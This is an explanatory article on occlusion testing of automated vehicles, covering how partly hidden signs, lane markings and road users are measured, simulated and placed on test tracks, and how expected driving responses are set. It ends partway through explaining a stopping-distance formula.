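# Occlusion testing of automated driving: how vehicles respond when signs, lane markings and road users are partly hidden

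## What an occlusion test is

An occlusion test measures how an automated vehicle responds when something blocks part of its view of an object it must react to. The object may be a traffic sign, a lane marking, a pedestrian or another vehicle. Testers hide part of the object, drive a real or simulated vehicle towards it, and compare the vehicle's steering, braking and speed with the correct response.

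An occlusion test might measure how a car responds to a stop sign partly hidden by a parked van. The testers first do a control run without the van. They then repeat the run at the same speed and on the same path with the van covering a quarter of the sign, then half, then three quarters. Each time, they record where the car starts to brake and how hard, and compare that with the braking it needed to stop. If the car stops with a quarter of the sign hidden but drives through with three quarters hidden, its limit lies between the two, and more runs can narrow it down.

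Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) came close to this design in simulation. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) drove a simulated car at a constant 30 mph towards a stop sign, first with a clear view and then with a parked ambulance covering part of the sign. Five recognition models processed the camera images, and each gave the sign a detection confidence from 0 to 1. The researchers required the average of the five scores to reach at least 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 m of the sign, which they gave as the car's stopping distance on dry asphalt. With a clear view, the average passed 0.75 well before that point. With the ambulance in good weather, the average was still close to zero at 25.55 m and rose above 0.75 only within 13.55 m of the sign.

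However, the simulated car held 30 mph throughout and never braked, so the study measured recognition and inferred the driving response. Many published occlusion studies do the same, which affects almost every conclusion one can draw from them.

### The six parts of a test

| Part | Meaning | Van example | Simulation by Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The road object that the test hides in part and the vehicle must respond to | Stop sign | Stop sign |
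| Occluder | The thing between the sensor and the target | Parked van | Parked ambulance |
| Occlusion level | The share of the target hidden from the sensor at a given moment, from 0% to 100% | A quarter, half, three quarters | "Low" or "moderate", with no percentage |
| Approach | The vehicle's speed and path | Same speed and line in each run | Straight road, constant 30 mph |
| Expected response | The steering, braking or speed that the test designer counts as correct | A stop at the sign | Confidence of 0.75 before 25.55 m, in place of a stop |
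| Measured response | What the vehicle did | Where and how hard it braked | None: recognition only |

An occluder has to stand in front of the target. Vassilev and colleagues list a fire engine parked behind the sign among their occlusions, but it camouflaged the sign, making it harder to pick out without covering it. A poor result in that case is weak evidence of how much of a sign a vehicle needs to see.

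The expected response must also include what the vehicle should not do. *Argus* (2025), a safety framework for automated driving systems, has rules of both kinds. Under the first, a vehicle violates a stop signal if its speed stays above a near-zero threshold for the whole time that it overlaps the zone the signal governs. Under the second, a vehicle is at fault if it slows almost to a standstill where no stop signal applies. An occlusion test needs both kinds of rule, because with only the first, a car that stopped beside every parked van would pass.

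One run per condition is not enough, because it can't show whether a change in the measured response comes from the occlusion or from ordinary variation between runs. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports how an automated vehicle responded to a stopped vehicle that jutted into its lane. Nothing hid the obstacle, so this was not an occlusion test, but it did measure variation between runs. The automated vehicle stopped in 168 of 252 runs. Each case had three runs, and in every case all three ended the same way, with stopping points that differed by at most 0.11 m. If a vehicle is that consistent, a shift of half a metre after the van arrives is probably due to the van.

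### From the sensors to the brakes

Automated vehicles usually carry cameras, lidar and radar. *Automated Driving Sensor Testing Vehicle* (Hohl, Milojevic and colleagues, 2021), a report from the Swiss federal research institute Empa, describes all three sensors, which the institute fitted to a Lexus. A camera produces an image, from which software picks out signs, lanes and people and has to estimate distance. Lidar measures distance directly by timing the return of laser pulses, and it maps the surroundings as a cloud of points. Radar works similarly with radio waves, and also measures an object's speed from the change in the echo's frequency.

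The camera matters most for a half-hidden sign, because the sign's meaning lies in its colour, shape and lettering. The other two sensors can help, within limits, to detect a half-hidden pedestrian or car. The lidar on Empa's Lexus had 16 beams, spaced two degrees apart vertically. At 25 m, that leaves gaps of nearly 0.9 m between beams, more than the height of a common US stop sign. Only one line of points might land on the sign, so an occluder over the sign's lower half could remove all of that line or none.

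The sensors also sit in different places. The Lexus had its lidar on the roof, its camera behind the windscreen and its radar at the front bumper, so a parked van could hide half of a target from one sensor and all of it from another. An occlusion level therefore applies only to one sensor at one moment.

Perception software turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, planning software chooses a path and a speed, and control software converts these into steering, throttle and braking. In the usual design, the description that planning receives is a list of objects. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) sorts the errors in that list by kind, and each kind can occur under occlusion. A half-hidden pedestrian may be missing from the list, listed with the wrong speed or position, or misclassified as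 a cyclist. Planning can cope with some of these errors better than others. For example, a car that misclassifies the pedestrian as a cyclist may still brake in time.

The rest of the driving system can compensate for a perception failure as well as add to it. Many vehicles carry a detailed stored map, and a car may stop at a sign its camera never found because the sign is on the map. A tester can therefore infer little about perception from a correct stop unless the sign is missing from the map. Vassilev and colleagues argue that cameras still have to find signs, since maps go out of date and temporary signs appear at roadworks and on school buses.

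Some newer systems do not produce an object list. They use an end-to-end model, which is a single learned model that maps the sensor data directly to a planned path or to the controls. Such a model may not output a detection confidence, in which case the test can score only the driving response.

The expected response also depends on who is responsible for the driving. A driver assistance system steers or brakes while a human remains responsible, so the expected response may be a warning or a late emergency stop. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, with no human ready to take over. Hohl and colleagues point out that testers can check an assistance function against a fixed list of requirements, but no list could cover everything an automated vehicle has to do.

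### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, testers record the system's outputs without letting them control the vehicle. In a closed-loop test, the outputs control the vehicle, so an early error changes what the sensors pick up next. The NIST stop-sign simulation was open-loop because the car's speed was fixed regardless of the models' outputs.

This distinction is especially important for occlusion, because the occlusion level depends on where the vehicle is. A car that slows at the first glimpse of red gives more of the sign time to come into view, while one that drifts slightly towards the kerb may lose sight of it completely behind the van. An open-loop test misses these effects because it feeds both cars the same sequence of images.

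Some open-loop scores seem to predict closed-loop driving better than others. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for driving systems tested both ways. The traditional score is the distance between the path a system plans and a reference path. Across seven systems, it had no reliable relation to closed-loop performance (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43), and the system with the smallest path error had the second-worst closed-loop score. A newer score, which combines collisions, staying on the road and progress along the route, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance across eight systems. These samples are small, and none of the results concerned deliberately hidden targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that small deviations building up over a drive may explain part of the remaining gap between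 open-loop and closed-loop results. An open-loop test of a hidden sign would also miss this build-up.

NIST is planning its own closed-loop set-up, which will connect its research vehicle to CARLA, the open-source simulator used in the stop-sign study. Any driving system could connect to the set-up, receive the state of the simulated world and send back vehicle actions. The stated aim is to judge whether the system made the best available choice, whereas current methods check only whether it crashed.

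### Partial occlusion, full occlusion and sensor blockage

Under partial occlusion, part of the target is still visible, as with the ambulance and the stop sign, while under full occlusion none of it is. The standard concern with full occlusion is a child behind a parked van who is about to step out. Full occlusion mostly tests planning, because no recognition model can find a child who is not in the camera image. The vehicle can only anticipate her by slowing down or leaving more room.

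Sensor blockage is dirt, tape or damage on the sensor that hides part of the scene. During Empa's tests, snow stuck to the lidar and covered a quarter of its field of view, yet the software that located the car on its map kept working. Blockage moves with the vehicle, while the effect of an occluder by the road changes as the vehicle passes it.

The two can be hard to tell apart in the data. When Hohl and colleagues soiled the radar with dirt, leaves and tyre debris, it went from almost never missing a parked van to missing it about 90% of the time at 40 to 50 m, then recovered as the car got closer. They could not explain this, but one of their guesses was that a leaf lay exactly in the direction of the van. If so, a blocked sensor had fully hidden a single target for part of the approach.

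### Perception capacity and robustness

Perception capacity is how little of an object needs to be visible for a car to respond correctly. Robustness is how consistently the car responds correctly as conditions worsen. A car can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose one car stops for a sign when 40% of it is visible, in sunshine or rain, while another needs only 30% in sunshine but 80% in rain. The second car has greater perception capacity in sunshine but is much less robust.

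Euro NCAP, the European body that rates the safety of new cars, uses the word robustness in a similar sense. Its 2026 crash-avoidance tests vary the standard scenarios with "robustness layers" such as darkness, roadside clutter, or a target that moves at a slightly different speed or angle. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues tested how some of these layers affect one camera and one radar. Darkness cut the camera's detection rate sharply and left the radar largely unaffected. A change in the target's heading, which Euro NCAP meant to challenge decision and control, also made the camera miss more distant targets. They measured the sensors alone and warn that a drop in a whole vehicle's performance may come from perception or control.

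A recognition score by itself measures neither property fully, partly because such scores often count all misses equally. A common one, F1, combines precision (the share of reported objects that exist) with recall (the share of existing objects that the system reports). If a system finds nine of ten nearby vehicles and reports nothing false, its F1 is about 0.95, whether the missed vehicle is behind and driving away or stopped half hidden in the lane ahead. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *EPSM* and propose weighting each miss by how likely and how severe a resulting collision would be. Their score reflects danger better, but it still measures perception rather than driving.

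Timing is another difficulty. In the ambulance run, the models recognised the stop sign with confidence, but about 12 m too late. In a night-time run with rain and the ambulance, average confidence reached 0.68 at 16.55 m, dropped to 0.55 three metres later, and passed 0.75 only at about 12.55 m. Vassilev and colleagues fear that such a drop could make the driving software stop braking partway through a manoeuvre. Another design might start braking at the first weak detection and continue until the car had stopped. The confidence curve would be the same for both designs, so only a closed-loop test would distinguish them.

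### The comparison with an eyesight test

Empa compared its project to an eyesight test for cars. In *Vision test for autonomous cars* (Klose, 2021), the project's leader, Miriam Elser, notes that people must pass a vision test before they get a driving licence and that professional drivers must repeat it. Her team wanted an equivalent for vehicles that were several years old and had covered thousands of miles. The Swiss Federal Roads Office, which helped to pay for the work, wanted a way to check automated systems regularly and independently of the manufacturers.

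The team wanted to know whether sensors deteriorate with age, but left that question for later work. It drove the Lexus round a 180-metre track in sun, rain, fog and snow, and with dirty sensors. For pedestrians, it used a person walking and mannequins placed along the track, and scored how reliably the sensors detected them. The project did not cover whether a car would have braked for them.

The comparison with an eye chart fails because human drivers also take a driving test, which examines how they respond to what they see. Testing a car's sensors does not show how the car will respond. A car with flawless sensors may still drive past a half-hidden stop sign, while one with a worn camera may stop because the sign is on its map. In their conclusion, Hohl and colleagues ask how driving performance relates to sensor performance. About their own Lexus, they say only that it could not drive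 safely at night in falling snow with the sensors it carried.

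## Measuring and producing the occlusion

The occlusion level is 1 minus the visible area of the target divided by its full area. If an unobstructed sign would fill 1,000 pixels of an image, and a parked van leaves 600 of them visible, the occlusion level is 40%. The visible area is usually easy to measure, but finding the full area requires either a second view without the occluder or an estimate of what that view would contain.

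Some papers mistakenly define the occlusion ratio as the visible share of an object instead of the hidden share. *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017), which presents a pedestrian dataset recorded mainly in German cities, defines it as visible area over full area. Its standard test group is pedestrians with a ratio of at most 0.35, which makes sense only if 0.35 is the hidden share. Anyone who reuses an occlusion figure should check whether it is the hidden or the visible share.

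### Pixels, boxes, body parts, points and lengths

A pixel mask marks every pixel that belongs to the target. Comparing the masks with and without the occluder gives the occlusion level directly and accounts for the real shape of both objects, but it is less precise at long range. In a camera image 1,920 pixels wide covering 60 degrees, a stop sign 75 cm across is about 31 pixels wide at 40 m and 125 pixels wide at 10 m. Misplacing the edge of a vertical occluder by one pixel changes the level by about 4 percentage points at 40 m and 1 point at 10 m.

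Drawing masks by hand takes a long time, so many datasets use rectangles instead. For CityPersons, annotators drew a line from the top of each pedestrian's head to the midpoint between the feet, and software turned the line into a full-body box 0.41 times as wide as it is tall. A second box fits tightly round the visible part of the body. The occlusion level is calculated from the areas of the two boxes.

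This measure can overstate or understate occlusion. A pedestrian standing sideways may be only 0.3 times as wide as she is tall. The tight box then fills 73% of the full-body box, so she counts as 27% hidden even though nothing is in front of her. If a pole covers the middle of a sign, the sign's left and right edges still show, so the tight box spans the whole sign and the measured occlusion is 0%.

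A third option is to score how much of each body part is visible. *NOMAD* (2023), a set of drone images for emergency response, assigns each part of the body a percentage. Annotators count the full percentage if more than half of the part is visible and half the percentage if less than half is visible. They then add up the percentages and place the total in one of ten ranges.

For lidar, the nearest equivalent to visible area is the number of laser points that land on the target. The raw count is a poor measure of occlusion because it depends heavily on distance. In *nuScenes* (2019), a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, objects have up to 12,000 points at 3 m but only up to about 100 at 80 m. A tester who has a control run without the occluder can divide the count by the control count from the same position. Without a control run, comparing objects at similar distances helps. *AmodalBox*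 (2026), which presents a way of labelling partly visible objects, sorts them by distance and then into three groups by number of points.

The occlusion level of a lane marking is better defined by length than by area, as the hidden length of paint divided by the full length of paint over a stated stretch of road. On a flat road, a metre of painted line 10 m ahead fills roughly 60 times as many pixels as a metre 40 m ahead, so a pixel count would be almost unaffected by hiding the far end of the line, which the car needs for steering. Gaps in a broken line do not count towards either length. If a 48 m stretch has four dashes of 3 m each, a heap of leaves 6 m long could hide a quarter of the paint or none of it, depending on where it lies.

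Ruan, Cui and colleagues, in *A Review of Occluded Objects Detection in Real Complex Scenarios*, describe work that treats an object as occluded when a recognition model's score for it falls below a threshold. This might be a useful warning for a car on the road, but a test has to avoid it. The occlusion is supposed to explain the score, so using the score to define the occlusion would be circular.

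### What "heavily occluded" means

Published results often report occlusion only as a band, such as "heavily occluded", and the bands differ between datasets. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) and *CrowdHuman* (2018) define their own bands. *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues, 2022) collects most of the others in the table below. The last column shows where a pedestrian who is 38% hidden would fall.

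| Dataset | Lightest band | Middle band | Heaviest band | 38% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Pedestrian | Partial: 1–35% | – | Heavy: 35–80% | Heavy |
| CityPersons | Reasonable: up to 35% | – | Heavy: 35–75% | Heavy |
| TJU-DHD | Partial: up to 35% | – | Heavy: over 35% | Heavy |
| Multispectral Pedestrian | Partial: up to 50% | – | Heavy: over 50% | Partial |
| CrowdHuman | Bare: up to 30% | Partial: 30–70% | Heavy: over 70% | Partial |
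| Daimler Tsinghua | Low: under 10% | Partial: 10–40% | Heavy: 41–80% | Partial |
| EuroCity Persons | Low: 10–40% | Moderate: 40–80% | Strong: over 80% | Low |
| KITTI | "Fully visible" | "Partially occluded" | "Difficult to see" | Up to the annotator |

The heaviest occlusion bands in Caltech and EuroCity Persons do not overlap. Caltech's ends at 80% occlusion, above which its annotators label the pedestrian as fully occluded, and EuroCity's begins at 80%. A recognition model could therefore do well on heavy occlusion in one dataset and fail in the other without the results contradicting each other.

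Researchers do not agree on the occlusion bands even for a single dataset. Gilroy and colleagues give 35–75% as the heavy band of CityPersons, while *Mask-Guided Attention Network for Occluded Pedestrian Detection* (2019) reports results on the same dataset for pedestrians who are 20–65% visible, or 35–80% hidden. The nuScenes bands are also defined by the visible share, and the lowest covers 0 to 40%, so a car that is 60% hidden is in the same band as one that is almost entirely hidden.

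More than 60% of the pedestrians in Caltech are fully visible, compared with fewer than 30% in CityPersons. An average over the "reasonable" group, which both datasets use, therefore mostly reflects results for fully visible pedestrians in Caltech, but much less so in CityPersons.

In all of these recordings, a model may miss a pedestrian for reasons other than occlusion. Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* that pedestrians in street scenes may also be far away, small in the image or badly lit, so one cannot tell from the occlusion band how much of a failure came from the occlusion. Their test set covers the range of occlusion more evenly. It contains 820 pedestrians in 724 images, hidden by 0 to 99%, with at least 55 pedestrians in every ten-point band. Some of the occlusions occurred naturally, and the researchers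 pasted in the rest.

### How Gilroy and colleagues calculate the level

To label that test set, the researchers used the method from *An Objective Method*, which replaces the annotator's guess with a fixed calculation based on body parts. It adapts the Rule of Nines, which doctors use to estimate how much of a patient's skin is burned. The medical rule covers the whole surface of the body, so Gilroy and colleagues changed the proportions to fit the one side that a camera can see. The calculation runs as follows:

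1. A recognition model locates 17 keypoints on the pedestrian (nose, eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles) and gives each one a visibility score.
2. Keypoints with a score below a threshold count as hidden.
3. A second model, Mask R-CNN, produces a pixel mask of the pedestrian. Any remaining keypoint that lies outside the mask also counts as hidden.
4. The visible keypoints determine which body parts are visible. The head needs a nose, eyes or ears. The upper torso needs both shoulders and the lower torso both hips, while each section of an arm or leg needs the joints at its two ends.
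5. Each visible part adds a fixed share: 9% for the head, 18% for each half of the torso, 4.5% for each upper or lower arm, and 9% for each upper or lower leg. The occlusion level is whatever is missing from the total.

The shares add up to 99% because the adapted version leaves out the groin, which has the remaining 1% in the medical rule. This error is harmless, but others could be larger. Each of the four leg sections counts as visible only if its knee is visible. On a strict reading, a thin rail that hides both knees therefore makes a pedestrian 36% hidden, even if it covers only a few per cent of her body. A car bonnet that hides everything from the knees down gives the same 36%.

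To check the method, the researchers inspected its results by eye on 320 images. For a further 200, they measured the mask of each fully visible pedestrian, pasted an occluder on top and measured the mask again. The method's estimates were closer to this pixel count than those from the CityPersons boxes. (The researchers' pixel-count formula, too, gives the visible share, although they call it an occlusion ratio.) The comparison was not fully independent, because Mask R-CNN produced the reference masks and is also part of the method.

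The method can also fail on the images that most need a label. Motion blur, low resolution or clothing that blends into the background can make it miss a pedestrian. It may report several people when an occluder cuts one person into several pieces, and it may label a cyclist as a partly hidden pedestrian. There may be no better automatic option for archive images, but a tester who places the occluder should measure the occlusion level directly, which is usually possible.

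### Equal areas can hide different information

Even an exact measure of the hidden area may be a poor guide to how hard the target is to recognise. On a stop sign 75 cm across with letters 25 cm high, a strip 25 cm high across the middle hides the whole word and 40% of the sign but leaves much of the octagonal outline. A board with a round hole 60 cm wide, centred on the sign, hides 39% of it, leaves most of the word and makes the visible part a red disc. A model that relies on the outline might therefore recognise the sign behind the strip but not behind the board, while a model that relies on the lettering might do the reverse.

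A test report should state which part of the target was hidden as well as how much. Gilroy and colleagues divided their 820 pedestrians into 568 whose heads were visible and 252 whose heads were not. In both groups, recognition worsened as occlusion increased, so head visibility did not explain the decline. The hidden part is more likely to matter for traffic signs, because two signs can share an outline and differ only in their text.

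### A pole in front of a stop sign

The level also changes as the vehicle moves. The stop sign above has an area of 0.466 square metres. Suppose a pole 10 cm wide stands 5 m in front of it, and a camera approaches with the pole always in line with the centre of the sign. Because the pole is closer to the camera, it hides a strip of the sign wider than the pole itself. When the camera is D metres from the sign, the strip is 10 cm × D ÷ (D − 5) wide and runs the sign's full 75 cm height.

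| Distance to the sign | Width of the hidden strip | Occlusion level |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 11.4 cm | 18% |
| 25 m | 12.5 cm | 20% |
| 15 m | 15.0 cm | 24% |
| 10 m | 20.0 cm | 32% |

The level is therefore a curve over the approach rather than one number. In this case, it rises slowly for most of the way and steeply at the end.

Most signs stand beside the road, which gives a very different curve. If the sign is 3 m to the side of the camera's path, and the pole lines up with the sign's centre from 40 m away, the pole appears to slide across the sign as the car approaches. It hides 18% of the sign at 40 m, 19% at 30 m, 13% at 25 m and nothing from about 21 m onwards. A result such as "the car coped with 18% occlusion" would fit both approaches, although in this one the car has a clear view for about the last 21 m.

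In the NIST stop-sign simulation, the models recognised the sign behind the ambulance only at close range. Without a curve of occlusion level against distance, it is unclear whether this was because more of the sign was visible or because it appeared larger in the image, and the two causes call for different remedies.

### Patches pasted onto recorded images

The cheapest way to produce an occlusion is to paste a picture of an occluder onto a recorded image, as Gilroy and colleagues did. The tester can set the size and position of the hidden area to the pixel. Nothing else in the image changes, so the original serves as the control.

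A pasted obstruction looks less natural than a real one. A pasted bush, for example, casts no shadow on the pedestrian behind it, and its edges or brightness may not match the scene. The patch also appears only in the camera image. Any lidar and radar data from the same drive still contain the unobstructed target, so a system that combines sensors would have an unfair advantage. Because the recording is fixed, the test can only be open-loop.

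Occlusion is harder to produce in video because the patch has to move and grow as a real object would. A patch that hides 25% of a sign in every frame simulates a sticker on the sign, whereas a pole or parked van would hide a share that changes from frame to frame.

### Objects placed in a simulator

In a simulator, the tester places a three-dimensional occluder in the scene, and the software computes what each sensor would receive. The tester can keep the position, speed, lighting and weather identical in every run, and can also make the test closed-loop.

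The simulator CARLA holds the exact position and size of every object, but its ordinary camera does not record which objects are visible. *nuCarla* (2025), a dataset made with CARLA, adds a second camera with the same position and settings. This camera produces an image in which each object has its own pixel value. The dataset uses these images to leave out road users hidden from all six of the car's cameras.

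The same paired camera can measure the occlusion level. A tester counts the target's pixels in each frame, then replays the car's recorded positions with the occluder removed and counts again. The replay matters in a closed-loop test because a car that brakes early in one run will not pass through the same positions in the next. This method could have measured the occlusions in the NIST study as percentages.

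Simulated leaves, paint and skin only approximate real ones, so a model trained on photographs may do better or worse on simulated images for reasons unrelated to occlusion.

### Geometric sensor models

Some virtual tests produce no images. They use a sensor model, software that takes the list of every object in the simulated scene and passes on only those that a given sensor could detect. *State-of-the-Art Sensor Models for Virtual Testing of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* classifies models that work from object lists and the sensor's field of view as low-fidelity. *Object-based sensor model for virtual testing of ADAS/AD functions* describes one that represents the field of view as a flat polygon.

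A sensor model that checks only range and angle does not account for occlusion. If the back of a truck 2.5 m wide is 20 m ahead, it blocks a strip 5 m wide at 40 m, because the hidden area widens with distance. A car directly in front of the truck at 40 m would be invisible. The model would still report the car to the planning software, and the test vehicle could brake for something it could not have detected, which would make its test result look much too good.

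Genser, Muckenhuber and colleagues (2023), in *Occlusion Model*, present a model that calculates both the field of view and the occlusion by exact geometry. They demonstrated it with camera measurements from a 2020 test campaign in Hungary and with three artificial scenes. In one scene, a truck in the next lane hid several road users. The other two were traffic jams, one with a car as the test vehicle and one with a truck. They compared the model with others that exclude only objects beyond the sensor's maximum range or angle. The comparison covered which objects a sensor could detect, not how a vehicle then drove.

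Such a model lets the tester control the line of sight exactly with little computation. It is useful for full occlusion, which mainly tests planning. It is less realistic for partial occlusion, because the tester can use geometry to calculate that 30% of a pedestrian is visible, but not whether a recognition model would detect her. Genser and colleagues suggest extensions that would crop the bounding box around a partly hidden object or shorten the sensor's range in bad weather, but neither would reproduce the errors of a real recognition model.

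### Physical occluders on a test track

On a track, a real van affects the camera, lidar and radar at once. The light, reflections and brakes are also real, so the tester can measure the driving response itself.

The tester can fix the size and position of the van exactly, but the occlusion level still depends on the path of the car. Suppose the van's edge is 5 m in front of the stop sign and the van covers half of the sign when the car is 10 m from it. If the car is 10 cm to the side of its planned line, the edge of the hidden area moves 10 cm across the sign and the occlusion level changes by 16 percentage points. At 40 m, the same error changes the level by about 2 points. The tester therefore has to record the car's position accurately in every run or work out the level afterwards from the camera recording.

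Outdoor conditions also vary. The sun moves between the control run and the run with the van, and a real bush sways in the wind. The targets are less realistic than the van, because testers use dummies instead of people in case the car doesn't stop. The track also has far less clutter than a street.

### Sensor blockage as a separate test

As a car approaches a sign, a pole near the sign hides more of it, while dirt on the camera lens hides less. A spot of 100 by 100 pixels covers half a per cent of a 1,920-by-1,080 image, but it can hide the whole sign at 40 m, where the sign is 31 pixels across. At 10 m, the sign is 125 pixels across and shows round the edges of the spot. The same spot may hide a pedestrian, a lane marking or nothing important. Researchers therefore grade the blockage itself rather than the share of one target that it hides.

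*Occluded nuScenes* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) degrades camera, radar and lidar data by set amounts. The data come from the nuScenes recordings, made by a car with six cameras, five radars and a 32-beam lidar. The dataset mostly simulates dirty, damaged or failing sensors rather than objects blocking their view.

| Sensor | Degradation | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dirt | Opacity of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 |
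| Camera | Water and blur | Opacity of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 |
| Camera | Scratches | Overlays of varying severity |
| Camera | Haze | Four blur sizes, from 15 to 251 pixels |
| Radar | One radar switched off | One of five, chosen at random in each frame |
| Radar | Missing points | 0–99% |
| Radar | Errors in position | Standard deviation of 0.1–2 m |
| Lidar | No data from one side | Front, back, left or right |
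| Lidar | No data from a wedge | For example 30°, 60° or 90° |
| Lidar | Missing points | 0–99% |

The settings are repeatable, but the same setting can degrade an image more with dirt than with water. Kumar and colleagues compared clean and degraded images with the structural similarity index, on which identical images score 1. At the three opacity settings, dirt lowered the score by 0.43, 0.73 and 0.88, while water lowered it by 0.28, 0.29 and 0.45. The heaviest water setting lowered the score about as much as the lightest dirt setting. The haze lowered it by only 0.07. An opacity of 0.3 also doesn't mean that 30% of the image is hidden.

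The researchers then ran three perception models on degraded data. The score for outlining vehicles fell from 47.4 to 34.3, a drop of 27.6%. The score for mapping the road layout fell from 70.9 to 60.1, and the score for detecting objects in three dimensions fell from 56.6 to 48.6. The tasks and scoring methods differ, so these drops can't be used to rank the models. Each model has only one score on degraded data, so the results don't show how quickly performance falls as the blockage gets worse. The tests measured only recognition and did not include any driving.

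Some of the degradations are less realistic than others. One switches off a different radar in each frame, whereas a broken radar would stay off. The lidar wedge is meant to imitate an obstruction such as a vehicle, but it contains no laser points, and a real vehicle would return some from its own side. Kumar and colleagues also kept all the original labels, so objects are still labelled in a region where the lidar has no data. They acknowledge that synthetic degradations only approximate real ones and describe the most extreme settings as stress tests.

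Real materials avoid part of this problem. *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, covers lasting damage and build-up on cameras, radars and lidars. The team, from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, listed types of degradation from published research and industry interviews. For cameras and lidars, it prepared acrylic panels, including sandblasted, tinted and shellac-coated ones. For radars, it used polyethylene panels with materials such as blacktop, epoxy, body filler and spruce needles.

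The team first ran static tests on single sensors with various targets and identified the degradations with the greatest effect. They then mounted the sensors and a reference system that recorded the true positions on a vehicle, and drove scenarios with a target vehicle at low, medium and high severity. Road grime and improper repairs greatly reduced the sensors' range and the number of points they returned.

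The last stage tested a vehicle's driver assistance system with degraded sensors, so this study observed the driving response as well as the sensor data. The outcomes ranged from no effect to worse performance to the system switching itself off. Stowe and colleagues attribute these differences to how the system processed the degraded signals and whether other sensors could compensate. Shutting down may be the correct response to a blocked sensor if the driver gets a clear warning, but it would rarely be correct when a van hides a stop sign and the sensors are working normally.

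Testing a sudden blockage requires covering a camera while the car is moving. In *Research on visual sensor occlusion test tools for autonomous vehicles*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed a device that covers a vehicle's exterior cameras, so that testers can check whether the driving system has a safe strategy when it loses some of them. They studied whether the device keeps working during emergency braking, a response the test may provoke. If the cover slipped as the car slowed, the camera would regain its view during the test, and the tester might wrongly credit the driving system with the recovery.

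## Setting the expected response and scoring the difference

Before the first run, testers should decide how the vehicle should respond when a known share of the target is hidden. If they set the pass criterion afterwards, they can fit it to whatever the car did. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* includes expected results among the necessary characteristics of a test case. The expected result is harder to define under occlusion, because a car that can't see a sign properly may be right to drive differently from one that can.

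The expected response can come from traffic law, a model of a careful human driver, a physical limit such as the stopping distance, or the vehicle's own control run, but each of these can be misleading.

### Traffic law

Traffic law is the obvious source of expected responses to signs and signals. *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018), written for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, matches road objects and events with suitable responses. The response to a stop sign is to decelerate and stop, and the response to a pedestrian crossing the road is to yield, decelerate or stop. The report describes these pairings as notional. They contain no numbers, so they don't distinguish a car that brakes gently from 60 m away from one that skids to a halt on the line.

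Traffic rules also differ between countries. UN Regulation No. 171 (EUR-Lex), which covers driver assistance systems, acknowledges that these systems may not be able to comply fully with traffic rules because the rules are so complex and varied. It relies on the driver to stay involved and compensate.

When most of a sign is hidden, a tester cannot rely on the law alone to set the expected response. Several US states, including Florida, do not enforce a sign that an ordinarily observant person could not have seen. A driver who passes a stop sign that is 95% hidden may therefore have broken no enforceable rule, although the junction is just as dangerous.

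### The careful driver in UN Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems. The systems steer and control speed at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it.

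An annex offers guidance on which collisions such a system must avoid. It describes a simulated driver who stands for a "competent and careful human driver". If this driver could have avoided the collision, so should the system. When another vehicle cuts into the lane, the simulated driver responds as follows:

1. The risk becomes perceptible once the other vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane.
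2. The driver takes 0.4 s to evaluate the risk.
3. Another 0.75 s passes before the car starts to slow down.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

These values can be applied to a stop sign, although the annex does not do so. At 30 mph, the car would travel 15.4 m before braking began, 7.6 m while braking built up and 8.2 m at full braking, so the driver would need about 31 m to stop.

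The model covers only vehicles that cut in, leave the lane ahead or brake ahead, and its driver can only brake, not steer. A greater limitation for occlusion is that the driver does nothing until another vehicle's movement crosses a threshold, so it would pass a parked van at full speed even if a child might be behind it. The United Nations regulation also requires the system to anticipate risks from other road users, including pedestrians. A car that slowed down for the van would meet that requirement but depart from the model.

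In the scenario closest to an occlusion test, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and may reveal a slower vehicle it was hiding. The simulated driver's 0.4 s starts when the leading vehicle is 0.375 m off centre. At that point, the leading vehicle still hides most of a vehicle of the same width, so the simulated driver is reacting to the leading vehicle's movement. A car that waits until it recognises the hidden vehicle will start braking later than the simulated driver, even if its recognition is excellent.

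In the regulation's original text, which Lexploria reproduces, the duty to avoid a vehicle that cuts in applies only if, among other conditions, that vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s. An occlusion test could similarly expect a response only after a stated share of the target has been visible for a stated time.

The simulated driver is a doubtful stand-in for a careful person. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* applied this model and a second one from the same annex to 38 near-crashes from real traffic in which another vehicle had cut in. One model did not behave like the competent and careful driver it was meant to represent, while the other seemed overly careful. A tester could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same run by switching between the two approved models.

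### The stopping distance

A car that recognises a stop sign too late cannot stop in time, whatever the law requires. Vassilev and colleagues at NIST calculate the limit with this formula:

stopping distance = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction coefficient between the tyres and the road. The result is in metres.

The first term is the distance covered during the reaction time. Dividing s by 3.6 converts it to metres per second, and multiplying by r gives metres.

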